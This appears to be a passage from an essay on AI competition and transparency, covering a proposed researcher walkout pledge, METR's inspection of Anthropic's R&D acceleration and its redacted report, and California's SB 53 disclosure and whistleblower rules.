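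The proposal has serious practical problems. The organisers must confirm that a signatory works at, say, Google DeepMind without Google finding out, and the proposal's author saw no risk-free way to verify a work email address. The survey the author wanted to run first would probably need approval from a research ethics board. People who walked out could lose their jobs, and those on US H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor.

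Researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba, both on the proposed list, might also face scrutiny from their government. A count of zero at either company would prevent the walkout, but it could result from fear as easily as from enthusiasm for the race. Leaving the Chinese developers out would make the trigger easier to reach, but American researchers might then refuse to sign. One reader calculated that xAI and Meta were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause could not work without xAI's staff either.

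AI is also making a walkout less effective. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports that by August 2026 Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. The proposal's author accepted that researchers' chance to have a major impact might be closing, but could not organise the pledge and offered it to anyone who would. Even if a walkout no longer slowed AI much, the counts would still be evidence of what researchers wanted.

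### METR inside Anthropic

Someone with access to a company's records can check what the company publishes against what it knows. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic's AI was improving and why. METR saw scores for unreleased models, data on training and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. It did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic denied a few of its requests.

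METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.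 It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a rival could have guessed 1.5 from it. For the developer in the earlier example, which normally makes a ninefold gain each year, an acceleration of 1.5 means a 27-fold gain and 1.97 means a 76-fold gain. Anthropic's own policy treated acceleration as dramatic once it reached a doubling, so it mattered that the sentence didn't show how close the figure was to 2.

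The public report did contain a warning. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also disclosed that it had an unreleased model, called Model 2, that seemed more powerful than Mythos, and that it was not slowing development broadly. METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The report understated the speed of progress, and a careful reader could have suspected this.

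Wang and colleagues could score the White House promises only from what companies published. METR's finding suggests how misleading that method can be, even with a company that publishes a lot. A document can pass every accuracy check and still leave a competitor with the wrong estimate. In this case, the competitor would have thought Anthropic slower than it was and might have felt less pressure to race.

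### The redactions

Readers of METR's assessment face a similar difficulty. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that the public must now rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

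The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he said, reduces the speed-up in the published scores to about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left visible. Both may be right, and outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the rest of that reasoning.

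McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and because publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". The second reason reflects Anthropic's second-order belief that at least some rivals will use whatever they learn to speed up. Anthropic held this belief in November, after Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all praised Amodei's call for pacing. The belief may well be right, but a company that wanted only to protect its lead would make the same redactions and could give the same reason.

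An earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had no redactions, although Anthropic could have cut or vetoed it. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report, so there was less to redact. The lack of redactions therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic was more open in October than in November. Deeper access seems to improve an inspector's conclusions but make them harder for the public to check.

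Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not asked for one when The Next Web described the August report in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### What an inspector could learn about motives

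None of this shows why the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid reaching its threshold, to keep a commercial secret, or to avoid publishing a number it thought was too high. Its later conduct makes deliberate concealment less likely, since it gave METR the private version and, five days after METR's assessment, declared that it had met the threshold. But it made that declaration in its prospectus, where it had a legal reason to be candid.

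METR set out to measure acceleration, so it did not need to study motives, but an inspector could study them by reading the records of a release decision. If managers shortened their tests because they expected a rival to launch that month, the inspector could later check whether the rival had really planned to. A mistaken expectation would support the misjudgement explanation, and a correct one would support competitive pressure. If nobody had mentioned a rival, the promise to test was probably just weak. People may write their minutes differently if they know an inspector will read them, so the inspector would learn most from decisions made before the inspection was announced.

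Inspectors could also help rivals learn about each other's models sooner. Model 2 finished training in July, and the public heard of it in mid-August. METR's report in November described two further models whose training had ended at most about three months earlier. Those delays are shorter than the eight months in Fudenberg and Koh's example, but a rival would need to know much more than that a model existed. METR's assessment also covered only Anthropic, so Anthropic's staff cannot yet learn as much about OpenAI from inspections as OpenAI's staff have learned about Anthropic.

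### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes some disclosure compulsory. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks.

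They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office regularly receives summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. These could cover a model like Model 2 long before any release, but rivals don't see them. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

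The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This gives companies some reason to keep their safety policies accurate. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter. A statement like "not yet by a factor of 2" would also be hard to punish if the company's central estimate really was below 2.

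SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. An employee who sues over retaliation and wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the company's response.

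The protection is too narrow to cover an engineer who works only on making models more capable, or a safety researcher who tells a newspaper that the company is too suspicious of OpenAI. Someone who signed the sealed pledge could not rely on it either. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of employees' reports. More reports could mean that companies had become more careless or that staff had become less afraid to report, so an increase would need to be read alongside a survey.

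SB 53 provides a dated record of each company's promises and its reasons for changing them. Researchers could compare the dates of those changes with the dates of rivals' releases. If companies weakened their promises mostly in the weeks after a competitor launched a stronger model, competition would be the likely cause, whether or not they had judged that competitor correctly.

### What each explanation predicts

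The predictions overlap most for the pledge. Employees in a prisoner's dilemma would also want everyone to stop together, so a high count alone would not show whether the cause is misjudgement or competitive pressure. The comparison with earlier forecasts is needed to distinguish them. The table assumes that one explanation is mostly right at a given company, but real results would probably be mixed. Executives might fit one column and their staff another.

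| Instrument | Leaders and staff misjudge rivals | Competition rewards racing | The promises were never firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: forecasts of rivals | Much too pessimistic | Roughly accurate | May be accurate, but have little effect on decisions |
| Survey: "Would you hold if you were sure rivals would?" | Mostly yes | Mostly no, but with support for an enforceable rule | Mostly no, with opposition to an enforceable rule |
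| List experiment on wanting a slowdown | Support well above what colleagues guess, and perhaps above direct answers | Support close to what colleagues guess | Support below direct answers |
| Sealed pledge | Counts exceed forecasts, and more people sign after seeing them | Many sign, about as many as forecast | Few sign, or many withdraw as the trigger approaches |
| Inspection of release decisions | Managers cite threats from rivals that rivals' own records contradict | Managers cite threats that rivals' records confirm | Managers drop safeguards without citing any rival |
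| SB 53 records | Companies weaken frameworks after false alarms about rivals | Companies weaken frameworks after rivals really move ahead | Vague frameworks from the start, or breaches with no link to rivals' releases |
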